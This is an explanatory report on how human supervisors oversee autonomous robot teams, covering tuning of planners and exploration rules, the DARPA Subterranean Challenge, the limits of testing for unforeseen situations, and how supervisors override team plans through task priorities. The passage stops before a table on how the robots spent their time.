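# Human supervision of robot teams and the limits of tuning their autonomous behaviour

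## What does it mean to tune a robot team, and what does its supervisor do?

A robot team is a group of robots that share one job, such as searching a mine after a collapse, and do most of the driving, walking or flying themselves. Before the robots go out, engineers tune their software so that they behave well in the situations the engineers expect. Tuning can be anything from setting a speed limit to a long course of training in simulation. Once the robots are out, a supervisor oversees the whole team, often from a distance and over a poor radio link, and may change its plans. An override is any action by the supervisor that replaces or redirects what the robots' software would otherwise have done.

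A run at a test site in Brisbane shows how a supervisor might step in where a robot team's tuned behaviour falls short. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the run as one of a series at the site, which belongs to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Three robots had half an hour to find 16 objects on a course that included a tunnel. One robot got through a narrow gap left by an added obstacle, then stopped because its software had generated no task for it on the far side. The supervisor, watching from a cabin on the site, considered steering it further by joystick until it began generating tasks again, or marking a couple of points on the map for it to drive to. He did neither because the experimenters had ruled out intervention for that run, and the team found seven of the 16 objects.

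This report examines the claim that no amount of tuning can prepare a robot team for every situation it will meet, and that a person who can override the team's plans should handle the situations that tuning misses.

### The autonomy stack

A robot's autonomy stack is the software that lets it sense, locate itself, map, plan and move without a person. Each layer uses the output of the layers beneath it. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical stack, which the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE built for wheeled and four-legged robots.

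The bottom layer consists of the sensors: a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses; an inertial sensor, which registers acceleration and turning; and several cameras. The next layer is localisation. GPS does not work underground, so the software estimates the robot's position by fitting each new lidar scan to the earlier ones. It also uses these scans to build a map of 15-centimetre cubes, each labelled occupied, free or unknown, with extra labels for rough ground and stairs.

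The planner uses this map to find a path towards a frontier, the boundary between mapped and unmapped space. It samples positions around the robot and discards those where the robot would collide or the ground is too uneven. A path follower turns the path into steering and speed. An object detector searches the camera images for whatever the team is looking for. A mission manager sits above these components and selects the robot's current task, such as exploring, returning to radio range with its findings, or dropping a radio relay.

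Robots that each plan well alone can still search the same corridor twice, so teams also need coordination. MARBLE's robots exchange records of where they have been, and their planner gives priority to paths that lead away from a teammate's track. CSIRO's robots assign tasks by auction. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) explains that each robot estimates the reward it would collect from a task, discounts it by the time it would need, and broadcasts the result as a bid, with the highest bid winning. No central computer runs the auction, so any group of robots within radio reach of one another can divide the work.

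### What designers can tune

Nearly every layer contains numbers that somebody has to choose, and speed is the simplest. CSIRO's drone could fly reliably at 2 metres per second in a tunnel three metres wide, but the team flew it at 1 metre per second. The slower speed gave the camera a better chance of spotting objects, and the drone had proved able to detect and avoid a dangling wire one millimetre thick at that speed. Flying at 2 metres per second was acceptable where the crew knew of no wire thinner than four millimetres, so the right speed depended on which hanging obstacles the engineers expected.

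Safety margins raise the same issue. Hudson and colleagues measured each of their robots and also recorded the narrowest passage that it reliably got through on its own:

| Robot | Width (m) | Narrowest reliable passage (m) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDroid LT2-F (small, tracked) | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| CSIRO Dynamic Tracked Robot | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision60 (four legs) | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| BIA5 All Terrain Robot (large, tracked) | 0.78 | 1.0 |
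| CSIRO Hexapod (six legs) | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Emesent drone | 1.07 | 2.0 |

A doorway 36 inches (about 0.91 metres) wide is wide enough for the body of the large tracked robot, but narrower than anything it had reliably handled. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that CSIRO's engineers later wrote a new planner specifically for narrow gaps. MARBLE's engineers instead gave their planner cautious values for the robots' width and height to keep them off unsafe paths. As a result, the planner could not find a way into some low or narrow spaces.

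A terrain setting shows how much can hang on one number. MARBLE's software scored the ground for its wheeled robots with the formula

τ = c₁(1 − |n·k|)³ + c₂K

where n is the direction in which a patch of surface faces, k points straight up, K is the curvature of the patch, and the score τ runs from 0 for easy ground to 1 for ground the robot cannot cross. For the competition final in 2021 the team set c₁ to 40 and c₂ to 4. On a smooth surface K is zero and only the slope matters. A slope of 30 degrees then scores about 0.1, while a slope of 45 degrees already scores 1, the same as a wall. Halve c₁ and the 45-degree slope scores 0.5.

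Exploration weights determine which path a robot takes when several are open. In a full comparison, MARBLE's planner scores each path with a weighted sum of four quantities. Changes of heading and height count against a path, while unseen volume and distance from teammates' tracks count in its favour. Biggie and colleagues also tried to make the weights matter less. The planner first considers the path that best continues the robot's present course, and accepts it if it offers enough unseen volume and separation from teammates. It runs the full comparison only if that path fails. They report that this spared them from retuning the weights for each type of environment.

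CSIRO had more trouble with rewards. Hudson and colleagues call tuning them "a challenging problem", and simplified it by sorting frontiers into three priority levels by size, using thresholds they chose from simulated and real data. The robots then followed the main passage before filling in the details.

Other settings are rules for switching behaviour. MARBLE's mission manager sent a robot back towards radio range once it had three unreported finds, or after it had explored for five minutes with one unreported find. On CSIRO's ground robots, separate behaviours followed the planned path, backed away from obstacles when the planner could find no path, and tried to prevent a fall when the robot tilted dangerously. Each behaviour checked whether it applied, and the applicable one with the highest priority took control.

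Engineers tune a learned policy through the conditions of its training instead of setting the behaviour by hand. Team CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies, used a walking controller trained entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). Tranzatto, Miki and colleagues (2022) explain in *CERBERUS in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that they randomly varied the robot's mass, the slipperiness of the ground, the pushes on its body and the noise in its sensors during training. Someone still has to decide, for example, how slippery the simulated ground may get.

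### From the joystick to full autonomy

How much control a person keeps can vary widely, even within one mission. Robinson and colleagues list four modes that CSIRO's system offered.

In teleoperation, the person drives one robot directly. Kottege and colleagues report that Team Coordinated Robotics, which had four months to prepare for an event in 2020, relied on this mode. Only one robot could move at a time. The supervisor drove the first robot in until the radio link could no longer carry the video, backed it up to where reception was good and left it there as a relay, then drove the next robot past it.

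With waypoint control, the person picks a point on the map and the robot finds its own way there. With directed autonomy, the robots plan and move on their own while the person sets tasks or priorities, for instance by marking a region as urgent. With full autonomy, the person gives no such input after the start, though in the Brisbane trials a person still confirmed the objects the robots reported.

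Supervision belongs mainly to the middle of this range. Supervisory control goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remote manipulators in the 1960s. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator steering an arm there by hand has to move a little, wait, and move again. Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell proposed sending the arm goals instead of movements. A computer beside the arm would run the control loop through its own sensors and motors, and the person would instruct it from time to time and watch the results. In Sheridan's later account, the supervisor plans, teaches the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. A robot underground may lose the signal altogether, which is an even stronger reason to put a capable computer at the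 far end.

Teams differ in how much human intervention they want. Tranzatto and colleagues call their approach "supervised autonomy". The person reasons about the map and assigns subtasks for the robots to carry out, and sends single waypoints only as a last resort. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed for very little human interaction but found in the field that some situations benefited from a quick intervention.

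### The Subterranean Challenge

Much of the evidence on supervised robot teams comes from one competition, the Subterranean Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) lists scenarios such as collapsed mines, searches under a city after an earthquake, and the rescue of lost or injured cavers. Separate rounds took place in mine tunnels in 2019 and in an unfinished nuclear power plant in 2020. The pandemic stopped a planned round in caves. The final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, combined all three kinds of terrain.

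DARPA's programme manager told Digital Trends that the teams received no maps of the courses or other prior information beyond the entrance. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 "artifacts", DARPA's word for the target objects and features, which included mannequins standing in for survivors, backpacks, mobile phones and pockets of gas. A report earned one point if it named the right class of artifact and placed it within five metres of its true position. The number of reports was limited, so teams had little room to guess. Robinson and colleagues give the limit in the final as 45, while Biggie and colleagues give it as 40. CERBERUS and CSIRO's team both scored 23, and CERBERUS won because it had reported its last artifact earlier. MARBLE came third with 18.

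Rock and concrete block radio signals, and Hudson and colleagues found that in the 2020 round, single robots and small groups lost contact with the base for up to ten minutes at a time. The supervisor can override a robot only while it is in contact, so during those minutes the robots ran on their autonomy stack as already tuned. Teams responded by dropping relays along the route and programming robots to come back and deliver their data.

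Each team could have five people set up the robots at the entrance, but only one could supervise them after that. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), an account of that team's earlier rounds, the rule was meant to limit human intervention and force a high level of autonomy. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) contrasts this arrangement with traditional exploration missions, in which a team of operators and scientists controls one rover.

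The supervisor also had to judge what the robots found. Object detectors make more mistakes in places unlike their training data, and CSIRO's team accepted many false alarms to avoid missing real artifacts. The supervisor checked every image and position before submitting a report, while the robots kept exploring. Kottege and colleagues report that a later analysis of the final concluded that the supervisor both enabled the mission and was its weak link, because one person's mental load could limit what the team achieved.

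### Measuring the supervisor's workload

Researchers usually measure that load by asking the supervisor. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and remembering it took
- physical demand
- temporal demand: how hurried the pace felt
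- performance: how well the person thinks they did, running from perfect to failure, so that a high number is bad
- effort: how hard they had to work to reach that performance
- frustration

In the original procedure the person then sees the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight w, and the overall score is the sum of weight times rating r, divided by 15:

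workload = Σ(w × r) / 15

A mental demand of 80 with the full weight of 5 contributes about 27 points. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, or compare each scale separately, as Robinson and colleagues did. A single number can hide five frantic minutes in an otherwise quiet half hour. The ratings are also one person's judgement after the event, so it is safer to compare runs by the same supervisor than to compare different people.

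## Why can tuning not cover every situation?

Engineers cannot tune a robot team well enough beforehand to remove the need for human supervision. A setting that suits one place fails in another, and conditions combine in more ways than anyone could test. However long engineers test, some kinds of trouble will first appear after testing ends. Robots will therefore face unanticipated situations, meaning those for which the designers neither tuned nor tested their behaviour. Biggie and colleagues, looking back on three years of work for the Subterranean Challenge, call it "impractical" to predict every capability that a search-and-rescue system will need.

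### A margin that closes a door

A planner usually keeps a robot away from obstacles by treating each obstacle as slightly larger than it is. Engineers call the added distance the obstacle margin or inflation radius. A robot of width w fits through a gap of width g only if the margin m fits on both sides:

w + 2m ≤ g

CSIRO's large tracked robot is 0.78 metres wide, so a doorway 0.91 metres wide leaves room for a margin of up to 6.5 centimetres on each side. If the engineers set the margin to 5 centimetres, the planner finds a way through. If they set it to 10, the robot needs 0.98 metres and the planner treats the doorway as blocked.

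The larger margin is safer because no robot follows its planned path exactly. Suppose the sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres (an invented figure). A robot whose path runs 5 centimetres from a pit prop will touch it about one time in ten, compared with about one time in 160 at 10 centimetres. A mine may have hundreds of props and rocks to pass, so 10 centimetres is the better margin everywhere except at the door.

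At the door, a path through the exact middle leaves 6.5 centimetres on each side, and the robot clips the frame about one time in ten. If slowing to a crawl halves the error to 2 centimetres, the robot clips the frame about once in 900 passes. But a robot that crawls everywhere will cover little of the mine in an hour. The engineers would like a wide margin at normal speed in the open and a narrow margin at a crawl in doorways, but no fixed combination of margin and speed gives them both.

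The map can also make openings look narrower than they are. If part of a door frame falls inside one of the 15-centimetre cubes of MARBLE's map, the software tends to mark the whole cube as occupied. A 0.91-metre doorway will then usually appear as five free cubes, or 0.75 metres, which is narrower than CSIRO's robot, so no choice of margin would let that robot through. For the spaces that MARBLE's robots could not enter because of their cautious settings, Biggie and colleagues suggest a finer local map and an automatic crouch under low ceilings. Both would give the robot new abilities, which tuning cannot do.

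Hudson and colleagues report a related problem with CSIRO's robots, which struggled with small doorways and zigzag barriers while exploring. The team responded by making its long-range and short-range planning use the same assessment of which ground a robot could cross. Otherwise, a robot can set off for a doorway it cannot enter.

### An exploration rule that fails outdoors

The rules for choosing where to explore also depend on the place, though the evidence for this is thinner and comes mainly from an interview in the Brisbane trials. After a run without any intervention, one of the two supervisors told Robinson and colleagues that the autonomy was not really programmed for the outdoors and sometimes got stuck there "because it sees gigantic frontiers that it thinks it should do".

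CSIRO's rule of taking the largest frontiers first makes sense in a tunnel, where the walls limit how large a frontier can be and a large one usually marks a large passage. On open ground nothing blocks the lidar, so the edge of the map forms one long frontier whether or not anything of interest lies beyond it. The rule would then keep sending robots towards the edge of the field, which is probably what the supervisor saw. An upper limit on frontier size might fix this, but it could also make a robot neglect a large cavern, and the 2021 final had wide-open caverns.

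The supervisor's explanation is one expert's interpretation of one run, and the run went fairly well. The robots found 14 of the 16 objects when he could not intervene, compared with 15 on the same course when he could. He complained that a stretch of tunnel went unexplored. As he understood it, the other robots had taken the big frontiers, and the remaining one searched small corners without detecting that a whole section had been missed.

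### Letting the settings change with the place

One response is to let the robot change its own settings as it runs. Researchers including Xuesu Xiao and Peter Stone have worked on this since 2020 under the name Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL). *APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that an expert has to retune navigation software heavily for each new environment.

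An ordinary planner takes the robot's state x (its position, sensor readings and goal) and a list of settings φ, and returns an action a, such as a speed and a rate of turn:

a = f(x; φ)

APPL leaves f alone and adds a second function, π, which picks new settings from the robot's current state and its previous settings:

φₜ = π(xₜ, φₜ₋₁)

*APPL* (2021) explains that the method treats the planner as a black box, so the learning system can learn which values lead to good driving without information about what each setting does. In the doorway example, π could learn to narrow the margin and reduce the speed whenever walls are close on both sides, while the planner checks for collisions as before.

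Depending on the method in the family, π can learn from a person's demonstration or corrections, or from trial and error in simulation, as in *APPLR*. Demonstrating or correcting requires people who can drive a robot, so *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) had users score the robot's behaviour while it drove.

In *APPLV*, a recent version of the method, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to choose the planner's settings. The model receives an overhead picture of the robot with the nearby obstacles and planned route drawn in. It takes about 0.4 seconds to produce each set of settings, which is too slow for steering the robot directly but fast enough for adjusting a planner that does the steering. Lu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good settings, taken partly from an expert's hand-written rules and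 partly from *APPLR*. They then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward for progress and penalties for collisions and delay.

They tested the result three times on each of 300 simulated courses that the model had not seen, taken from BARN, a benchmark of narrow passages and dense obstacles. They also ran a real wheeled robot three times on each of two physical courses. The table compares the expert's rules with the fully trained model for four planners (DWA, MPPI, TEB and DDP).

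| Planner | Source of settings | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Physical runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | expert's rules | 82.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0 of 6 |
| DWA | APPLV | 87.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1 of 6 |
| MPPI | expert's rules | 84.5 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 3 of 6 |
| MPPI | APPLV | 89.7 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 6 of 6 |
| TEB | expert's rules | 86.6 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 1 of 6 |
| TEB | APPLV | 90.3 | 8.9 | 0.7 | 2 of 6 |
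| DDP | expert's rules | 89.5 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 2 of 6 |
| DDP | APPLV | 94.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6 of 6 |

Changing the settings as the robot moves clearly helps. It beat the expert's rules with every planner, even though those rules already adjusted the settings to things like the width of a corridor. Engineers can tune the rule that chooses the settings, so the fact that no single setting suits every place counts less against tuning than it first seems to.

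The training still left a trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing in time. With the TEB planner, the trial-and-error stage cut the share of runs that ran out of time from 9.2% to 0.7%, but raised the share that ended in a collision from 0.8% to 8.9%. The success rate barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.3%, because the added collisions nearly offset the reduction in timeouts.

Settings that work in simulation can also fail on physical robots. With the learned settings, DWA and TEB reached the goal in 87% and 90% of simulated runs, but in only three of twelve real ones. Lu and colleagues trace this to small errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, which distorted the obstacle map that both planners rely on. The obstacle margin no longer suited the map, so the planner could not find a path. MPPI and DDP work mostly from the direct laser readings and completed all their physical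 runs. The choice of planner also mattered as much as the choice of settings. In simulation, DDP with an expert's rules did better than DWA with the best learned settings. Adding training examples improved performance only up to a moderate number, after which it levelled off or fell.

The same benchmark underlies the BARN Challenge, a yearly competition in which teams try to get a standard wheeled robot from start to goal as fast as possible without touching anything. Its organisers publish a report on each round under the same title. In the first, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), they called the task "far from being a solved problem". In the report on the 2023 round, they described progress towards systems that worked in many courses without adjustment, though extreme clutter and higher speeds still gave many teams trouble. In the report on the 2024 round,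 they noted new machine-learning approaches.

That shift did not continue in the later finals. In their report on the 2025 round, Xiao, Xu and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rules to encourage robustness, and every team in the physical final used classical methods without machine learning. The same happened in Vienna in 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues' latest report. On the 2026 BARN Challenge page, the organisers still describe robots that collide or get stuck in new, tight spaces.

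Five years of specialist work on one narrow task have therefore reduced the failures without ending them. The task also suits tuning unusually well, because the obstacles stand still, everyone uses the same robot, and the teams know in advance what kind of course to expect. A new BARN course changes the layout but doesn't add hazards such as fog or a trapdoor that drops behind the robot.

### A million combinations

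Fog and trapdoors belong to the second step of the argument, which concerns the number of situations. Suppose an engineer lists 20 things that may or may not be true of a place or a moment. The floor is wet, the passage slopes, dust hangs in the air, a door has closed since the robot last passed it, the radio link is down, another robot is near, and so on. Each can be true or false, so the number of combinations is

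2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a million ways. Testing each combination once, in a half-hour run like those in Brisbane, would take about 60 years around the clock. Real conditions are also rarely yes-or-no. A slope can have any angle, and whether MARBLE's wheeled robots would attempt one depended on the difference between 30 and 45 degrees.

For a team, the number of combinations grows much faster. If each of three robots can face its own combination of the 20 conditions, the team can face 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. The robots also change one another's conditions. In one Brisbane run, a four-legged robot walked onto another that the crew had left standing where robots could go. MARBLE's robots appeared to one another as fast-approaching obstacles, and the planner could not find new routes quickly enough to avoid them. The engineers solved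 this problem with a rule that made the lower-priority robot wait while the other passed, but they could do so only because somebody had foreseen it.

The large number of combinations can mislead, however, because robots do not need a separate setting for each one. One general mechanism can cover very many of them. In the 2021 final, a trapdoor closed a corridor that one of MARBLE's robots had just used. The team's planner routinely checked its stored routes against the latest map, so it marked the route through the corridor as impassable. The same check covers a rockfall, a parked vehicle or a shut door.

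Testers do not need to try every combination either. If trouble comes only from pairs of conditions, eight well-chosen runs are enough to include every combination of any two of the 20. Software engineers use this method, known as combinatorial testing. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in several kinds of software and found that each came from the interaction of at most six conditions.

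The limits of tuning depend on how often conditions combine to cause trouble that none of them would cause alone. Desktop software may be a poor guide to this, because a robot's body and surroundings also play a part. In the final, one of MARBLE's four-legged robots slipped on a slick, steep rock. The fall was so sudden that the localisation software lost track of the robot's position, and the map then gained a long, winding corridor that did not exist. An engineer could have foreseen each of these events separately, but the robot had no routine for standing up again or for resetting its position after a fall.

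### What testing leaves over

Engineers find many such chains by testing. To judge how many remain, they need an estimate of something they have by definition not seen. The mathematician I. J. Good published one in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had developed while they worked on German ciphers during the Second World War. Let n be the number of events seen so far and N₁ the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

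chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose a robot company has logged 10,000 interventions and sorted them into 1,000 kinds. Some kinds, such as a robot stuck behind a parked car, have occurred hundreds of times, but 500 have occurred only once. The estimated share of the next interventions that will be of a kind the company has not dealt with before is then 500 / 10,000, or 5%.

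This works because the next event is about as likely to be of a new kind as an event picked at random from the log would be to someone who had seen only the others. The picked event's kind would be new to that person exactly when it occurs once in the log, which is true of 500 of the 10,000 events, or 5%.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort events into kinds. Counting "stuck behind a parked car" and "stuck behind a parked van" as different kinds, for example, raises the number of kinds seen once. It makes sense to group two events only if one fix would deal with both. The estimate also assumes that the next event comes from the same surroundings as the earlier ones, but a mine rescue team, for example, seldom works in the mine where it practised.

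How quickly more testing shrinks the remainder depends on how the number of kinds grows. If there are only 1,000 kinds in all, the company in the example has already seen them all and the supply of surprises is at an end. But the number may keep growing. Suppose it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of events:

K(n) = c × n^0.5

With c = 10, this gives the 1,000 kinds in the log of 10,000 events. New kinds arrive at a rate equal to the slope of this curve:

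dK/dn = 0.5 × c × n^(−0.5)

At 10,000 events the slope is 0.05, which agrees with the Good-Turing figure of one in 20. At a million events it is 0.005, or one in 200. A hundredfold increase in testing cuts the rate of new kinds only tenfold, so another tenfold cut would take 100 million events in total.

The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. The vocabulary of a large collection of English texts grows roughly this way, with an exponent usually between 0.4 and 0.6, and new rare words keep appearing however much one reads. Checking whether a robot team's problems follow the same pattern requires the team's own logs. The smaller the exponent, the faster testing makes new kinds of problem rare.

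Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this is a concern in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). A comparison like his involves two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, while the other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

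If engineers test both cars for a billion miles and fix everything that goes wrong, the first car will meet each kind of surprise about ten times, and they will fix nearly all of them. The second car will meet only about 1% of its kinds, so after the fixes it will still meet a dangerous surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Before the tests, nobody could have told the two cars apart by their accident rates. Koopman concluded that finding and fixing problems one by one may never make a car like the second safe enough, and that it also needs a way to detect that it has met a surprise.

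MARBLE's experience is a small example of this. The team tested in a mine, a car park and a university building, and accepted a change only after it had worked repeatedly. Biggie and colleagues believe that this removed every significant error except what they call the "Poisson distributed fatal error", which strikes at random and ends a robot's mission. In the final, two of their four robots suffered such errors within three minutes of each other. One was the robot that fell on the rock, and the other had a hardware failure that they later attributed to vibration. If such errors average one for every two robots sent out, all four will survive only about one mission in seven (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), though two failures are far too few to estimate that rate with any confidence. A supervisor at a screen could not have repaired either robot, so supervision cannot make up for everything that tuning misses.

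Robotaxis now provide the largest body of experience. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was expanding to 15 US cities, with more to come, and that its cars kept meeting new situations they had "no script to handle". This fits a limit of the Good-Turing estimate, which assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones. A log from one city is therefore a poor guide to how often surprises will occur in a city with different weather, road layouts and habits.

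Newspapers can have more and more glitches to report even while a company's cars improve steadily per mile. Suppose that the company's log has become a hundred times longer and that new events now arrive a hundred times faster. On the square-root curve, each event is only a tenth as likely to be of a new kind, but the company meets ten times as many new kinds each day.

A fleet of driverless cars can perform very well on average and still have trouble with situations nobody prepared it for. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion piece for Streetsblog, Tsipursky (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. But he points out that crash figures, the usual measure of safety, leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator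 warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders.

### From a gap in the tuning to a person who fills it

All this makes it very likely that a robot team will meet situations for which nobody tuned it. It does not yet follow that a person should handle them. A simple sum shows what is missing:

gain from a supervisor = N × p × b − c

N is the number of unanticipated situations in a mission, and p is the share of them that the supervisor learns of in time. The benefit b is how much better things turn out, on average, when the person acts than when the robot copes alone or makes a safe stop (halts in the least dangerous way available). The term c covers everything the team loses by having the person involved.

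The argument about tuning concerns only N. Suppose a search team meets four unanticipated situations in a mission, the supervisor learns of half of them in time, and each intervention leads to one more object found. If delays caused by supervision reduce the total by half an object, the net gain is 1.5 objects. If each intervention adds only a fifth of an object on average, supervision produces a net loss of 0.1 objects, even though N has not changed. The case for a human supervisor therefore needs three further premises: that people handle the unforeseen better than the robot or a safe stop would, that they learn of it in time, and that the losses caused by supervision are acceptable.

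The best evidence that people do better comes from cases where they recognise something the robot's software cannot interpret. In the 2021 final, MARBLE's planner could find no path through dense fog, so the supervisor drove the robot through by camera and then handed control back. The robot that stopped beyond a narrow gap in Brisbane probably needed even less help.

In both of these cases, however, the supervisor knew the robots very well or faced a familiar sort of obstacle. The two supervisors in Brisbane had each taken part in about 100 runs, and one said after a run, "I feel like I've seen it all at this point." Such experienced people may be good at handling problems they have seen before but the robot's software has not, though engineers could also tune the software for those problems before the next run. The supervisor's advantage may disappear when the situation is new to them too.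 One of the two supervisors said there were environments he knew so little about that he could not protect a robot in them. Many people who walked the course after the final slipped on the same kind of rock that had brought down MARBLE's robot. In a cave run before the Brisbane trials, supervisors who distrusted the autonomy took control and rolled the robots over.

The comparison with a safe stop depends heavily on where the robot is. In an empty mine, a stopped robot loses time and may block a passage, but on a street it may block a fire engine. Tsipursky argues that manufacturers should have to show regulators what a robotaxi does in a situation its normal procedures don't cover, and that the default action should be one they have tested. A better default leaves less for a person to add, but he also wants authorised people to have a reliable way to intervene, with defined limits on what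 a remote helper may do.

Robots are also getting better at making judgements that once needed a person. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, the same overhead pictures and asked it to choose the planner's settings, without any training for the task. With the DDP planner, the robot reached the goal in 92.5% of simulated runs using GPT-4o's settings, against 89.5% using the expert's rules. GPT-4o was too slow for the real robot, and choosing settings on a BARN course is very different from interpreting fog. Still, a supervisor's advantage over the autonomy of 2021 does not show how large the advantage would be over later systems.

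To learn of trouble in time, the supervisor first needs some sign of it. One of the Brisbane supervisors said he could not know about a motor fault until he got round to checking that robot and saw that it had not moved. A robot that wastes its time on huge outdoor frontiers may be even harder to notice, because it looks busy. In the final, MARBLE's robots passed six objects that neither their detectors nor the supervisor reported. Information about three of these reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice it but might have done so with a better display. The other three were in places from which the robots could not communicate, so a better radio link might have helped.

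The time available for helping a robot also varies greatly with the problem. A robot that has run out of tasks can wait ten minutes for help and lose only that time, but one that slips on a rock is on its side within about a second, before any picture of it reaches the base. Supervisors can therefore help mostly with slow problems, or with fast ones they see coming, for example by keeping a robot out of a dangerous area.

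Relying on a supervisor has drawbacks because one person's attention is limited. While a supervisor steers one robot by joystick, nobody watches the others, and steering the robot in the fog took almost ten minutes of an hour-long mission. In Brisbane, supervisors who could also direct the robots took an average of 1 minute 41 seconds between looking at a reported object and submitting it, compared with 31 seconds for those who could not. A less visible drawback is that the team may have to be smaller. MARBLE sent in only four robots so that its supervisor could keep track of them, although Biggie and colleagues thought a larger fleet might have explored faster.

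When nothing unanticipated happens, supervision has these drawbacks and no benefit. On the last course in Brisbane, one supervisor's team found all 16 objects with his help, then found them all again without it, about four minutes sooner.

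## How does a supervisor override a team's plan without driving every robot?

An order that takes seconds to give and stays in effect for minutes requires much less of a supervisor's attention than steering by joystick. CSIRO's team had few such orders in the 2019 mine round. Its supervisors had little time to train with the autonomous exploration beforehand, so they mostly sent robots from waypoint to waypoint. Every waypoint needed a working radio link, and Hudson and colleagues report that fixing the links took up much of the supervisors' time. By the 2021 final, the supervisor could instead change the list of jobs that the robots divided among themselves.

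### Changing what the robots bid for

Suppose a robot in CSIRO's auction stands where a tunnel forks, and scores each branch by subtracting a travel penalty from the value of exploring it. Both branches are worth 10, but the penalty is 2 for the near branch and 6 for the far one. The near branch scores 8 and the far branch 4, so the robot bids for the near one. The supervisor has reason to think that survivors are in the far branch, and draws a region on the map that doubles the value of everything there. The far branch now scores 20 − 6 = 14, so the robot bids for that one instead. The supervisor has not sent any particular robot, and a teammate closer to the far branch could outbid this one.

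CSIRO's real rule shrinks the reward with time instead of subtracting a cost. For a robot with nothing else to do, a task with reward c that it would finish after time t earns a bid of

bid = c × λᵗ

where λ is a number below 1 that the engineers choose. If the travel costs above are times and λ is 0.9, the near branch earns a bid of 8.1 and the far branch 5.3. Doubling the far reward raises its bid to 10.6, which wins as before. With λ at 0.8, however, the bids are 6.4 and 2.6, and doubling the second gives only 5.2. The robot still goes to the near branch. A supervisor who could only multiply rewards would have to know the discount and do this arithmetic in the middle of a search.

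The team got round this by giving every task a priority level as well as a reward. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* that a higher priority counts as an infinitely higher reward. The robots compare rewards only between tasks of equal priority, so raising the far branch by one level puts it first however heavily its reward is discounted. The method is blunt, because a robot will pass any number of quick tasks to reach one distant task of higher priority. A low priority also doesn't ban a task, since a robot that has finished everything else may still take it on.

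Each robot in this system plans several tasks ahead in an ordered list. Its bid for a new task is how much adding that task would raise the list's total discounted reward. A robot that will pass a junction anyway can bid high to drop a radio relay there, while one that would have to turn back bids less because the detour would delay its other tasks.

The supervisor's computer also takes part in the auction but never bids, because it cannot move. It passes bids between robots and broadcasts the supervisor's changes to the task list. Each task appears as a pin on a three-dimensional map, and the supervisor can right-click a pin to cancel the task or assign it to a robot, even if another robot is already carrying it out. Only the supervisor can create tasks to drive to a chosen spot or drop a relay, and these start with a higher priority than the robots' own tasks. The rest of the team adjusts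 without further orders. In an example from Hudson and colleagues, the supervisor calls one robot home and another immediately picks up the tasks the first robot released.

A priority region changes the priority of many tasks at once. The supervisor can limit it to certain robots or to one type of task. One kind is a shape on the map, such as a box, which affects the tasks inside it. This suits places the robots have already mapped. The other kind follows the network of passable routes outwards from the base, so it also affects every task beyond the marked spot. The supervisor can therefore prioritise a passage without knowing where it leads.

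In the final, the supervisor used priority regions to steer Bear, one of the large tracked robots. He suspected that a big unexplored area lay to Bear's right, so he placed a low-priority region on the left and a high-priority region on the right. Bear took the tasks on the right and later found a large cave. Chen and colleagues report that his regions sometimes did not cover the whole area he meant, and the robots then chose tasks he had not intended. He could not adjust a region after sending it. The screen also did not show why a robot had picked a task, so he had to guess.

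Chen and colleagues also measured how each ground robot spent its time in the final. In the table, "guided" means the robot was carrying out tasks that the supervisor had created, assigned or prioritised. "Direct" means it was following a list of commands or being driven by the supervisor.

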